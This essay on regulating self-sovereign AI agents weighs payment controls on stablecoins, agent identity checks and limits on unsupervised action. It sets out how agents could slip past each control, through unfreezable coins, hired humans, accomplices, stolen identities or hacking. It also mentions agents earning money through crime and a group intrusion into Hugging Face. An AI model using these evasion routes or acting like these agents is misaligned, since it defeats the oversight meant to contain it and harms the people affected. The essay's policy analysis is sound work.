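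Ball opposes banning all such agents because a ban would leave crime as their only source of income. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. His concern is reasonable, but letting agents work legally may not be enough to keep them honest. He expects competition to push pay for online work down to subsistence level. An agent that saved $200 a week from honest work would have about $20,000 after two years, while one that saved $2,000 a week from crime would have as much after ten weeks. The threat of a blacklist would deter an agent interested only in money if criminal agents were usually blacklisted and lost their savings within those ten weeks.

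An agent could also have a limited legal status, like a company's. Qu and colleagues suggest that it could then be sued or fined and required to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood might let people escape blame for agents they had released, so anyone who materially helped or profited from an agent should remain liable. But a fine works only if a court can reach the agent's money.

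Ball proposes making it hard for self-sovereign agents to affect the physical world. They might not be allowed to buy houses, for example, or operate a bulldozer without a responsible human. Agents could get around such limits by hiring people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already pay people to do physical tasks.

Ball and Barnett disagree most about defence. Ball thinks that if nobody can prevent self-sovereign agents, there is a plausible case for more open-weight models, so that people can defend themselves. Barnett would try to prevent the release of dangerous models, since nobody can take them back. Both could be right about different models, because publishing a model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, while publishing one that designs pathogens probably would not.

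Adapting also requires early action. Ball says nobody is close to building the identification system, and he doubts that the US government could lead the work, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. He thinks a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet might have to build it. The system would also be hard to undo, because his plan gives human users unique identifiers too. He wants to keep anonymous speech possible by letting people prove they are human without saying who they are, but a later government might not keep that protection.

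### Controls on money

An agent without a bank account will probably use cryptocurrency, often a stablecoin, whose price follows a currency such as the dollar. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) warns about payments between "unhosted" wallets, which people control directly rather than through a company. An agent would also hold its own money in this kind of wallet.

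According to CoinGeek's *Stablecoins*, an article on a cryptocurrency trade site, FATF welcomes rules that make issuers build in a way to freeze coins. But FATF also warns that criminals may move to coins that nobody can freeze, such as DAI. An agent could also switch to such coins if it found sellers of computing power who accepted them.

Controls on money could still raise an agent's costs. If sellers charged 10 per cent more for payment in an unfreezable coin, that would have the same effect as the 10 per cent rise in rent that stopped the barely profitable population in the earlier example. Such controls would have little effect on an agent whose owner paid its electricity bill.

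Few countries have such controls so far. Only a limited number have rules aimed at stablecoin businesses, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF Targeted Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets*, a law firm's summary. In August 2026, American regulators were trying to apply customer identification rules to stablecoins that pass through wallets and exchanges (PYMNTS, *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026). An industry group objected to extending the rules to decentralised networks (PYMNTS, *Crypto Group Urges Regulators to Keep Stablecoin KYC Away From Wallet Transfers*, 2026). In October, the US Treasury's financial crimes office withdrew two older proposals on how financial institutions handle digital assets (PYMNTS, *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling Effect*, 2026).

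### Identity checks

Work on identifying agents has started, though its purpose isn't settled. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the subject came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the engineers who write internet standards. She asks why people want to identify agents and what it would mean for the people the agents act for. The Business Times' *AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID* reports that the US standards agency is considering digital passports that other computers could check cryptographically. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on the subject in July with the support of 54 governments.

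A passport shows which agent is making a request, but not whether anyone authorised the request. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes this gap, which companies are trying to close with human approval and other checks. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to a responsible person and gives the agent permissions that expire or can be withdrawn. Vahtras runs Estonia's e-Residency programme, which gives foreigners a digital identity, so she has an interest in such schemes.

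Biometric Update points out that standards can specify how an agent proves its identity but can't make anyone check it. Governments would have to require the checks and punish companies that skip them. If only some countries did so, agents could deal with companies elsewhere.

Good identity checks can also make other controls less drastic. With a reliable way to check nationality, Anthropic could have obeyed the June order without shutting down two models for everyone.

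The main advantage of identity checks is that they don't depend on finding the agent's chips. An agent on a hidden machine still has to deal with companies to order goods, borrow money or rent servers, and each company can ask who it is.

### Rules based on autonomy

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how long an agent may act without a human, regardless of how much computing power it uses. He argues that training compute is a poor measure of an agent's danger because much of the agent's planning ability comes from computation after training. Inference compute is also hard to use as a measure because agents can save results for later use or share the work.

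His simplest rule lets an agent take $T$ actions in a row if there is enough evidence that every sequence of $T-1$ actions carries very low risk. The agent must then stop or ask a human. Regulators might count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a command to another company's computer. A developer would tell them what the agent may do, how many actions it may take alone, and why shorter sequences are safe.

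Gathering that evidence would be difficult. Even with only ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step sequences, so testers could try only a small sample. If regulators added one step a week, raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 steps would take 19 years. Raising it by 10 per cent a week would take less than a year, but would require much more confidence that longer sequences resemble shorter ones. Osogami intends his approach to slow the growth of autonomy.

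The rule would suit companies that want to sell agents legally. Osogami admits that malicious people could evade it, though the law could punish them. He also has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. This matters because, in the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a limit on each agent's actions would not have limited what the whole group did.

### Which agents these controls would miss

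| Control | What it makes harder | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on payments | Renting servers and paying for copies | Those using unfreezable coins, stolen computing power or a sponsor's money |
| Identity checks | Opening accounts and trading | Those with accomplices, stolen identities or hacking skills |
| Limits on autonomy | Long unsupervised tasks on lawful services | Those whose owners ignore the rule, and groups that cooperate by chance |

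These controls allow regulation to succeed in part. Each can reduce some agents' income, slow their copying or limit what they can do, even if it misses many others. A government that wants fewer and weaker agents can count this as success. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that will accept much less certainty, and therefore less safety.

Combining the controls helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If an agent had to pass three independent checks and each stopped 60 per cent of agents, only 6.4 per cent would pass all three. But if one agent in twenty had a human accomplice who could get it past every check, about 11 per cent would pass, and nearly half of those would have accomplices. More checks of the same kind would mostly stop agents without accomplices.
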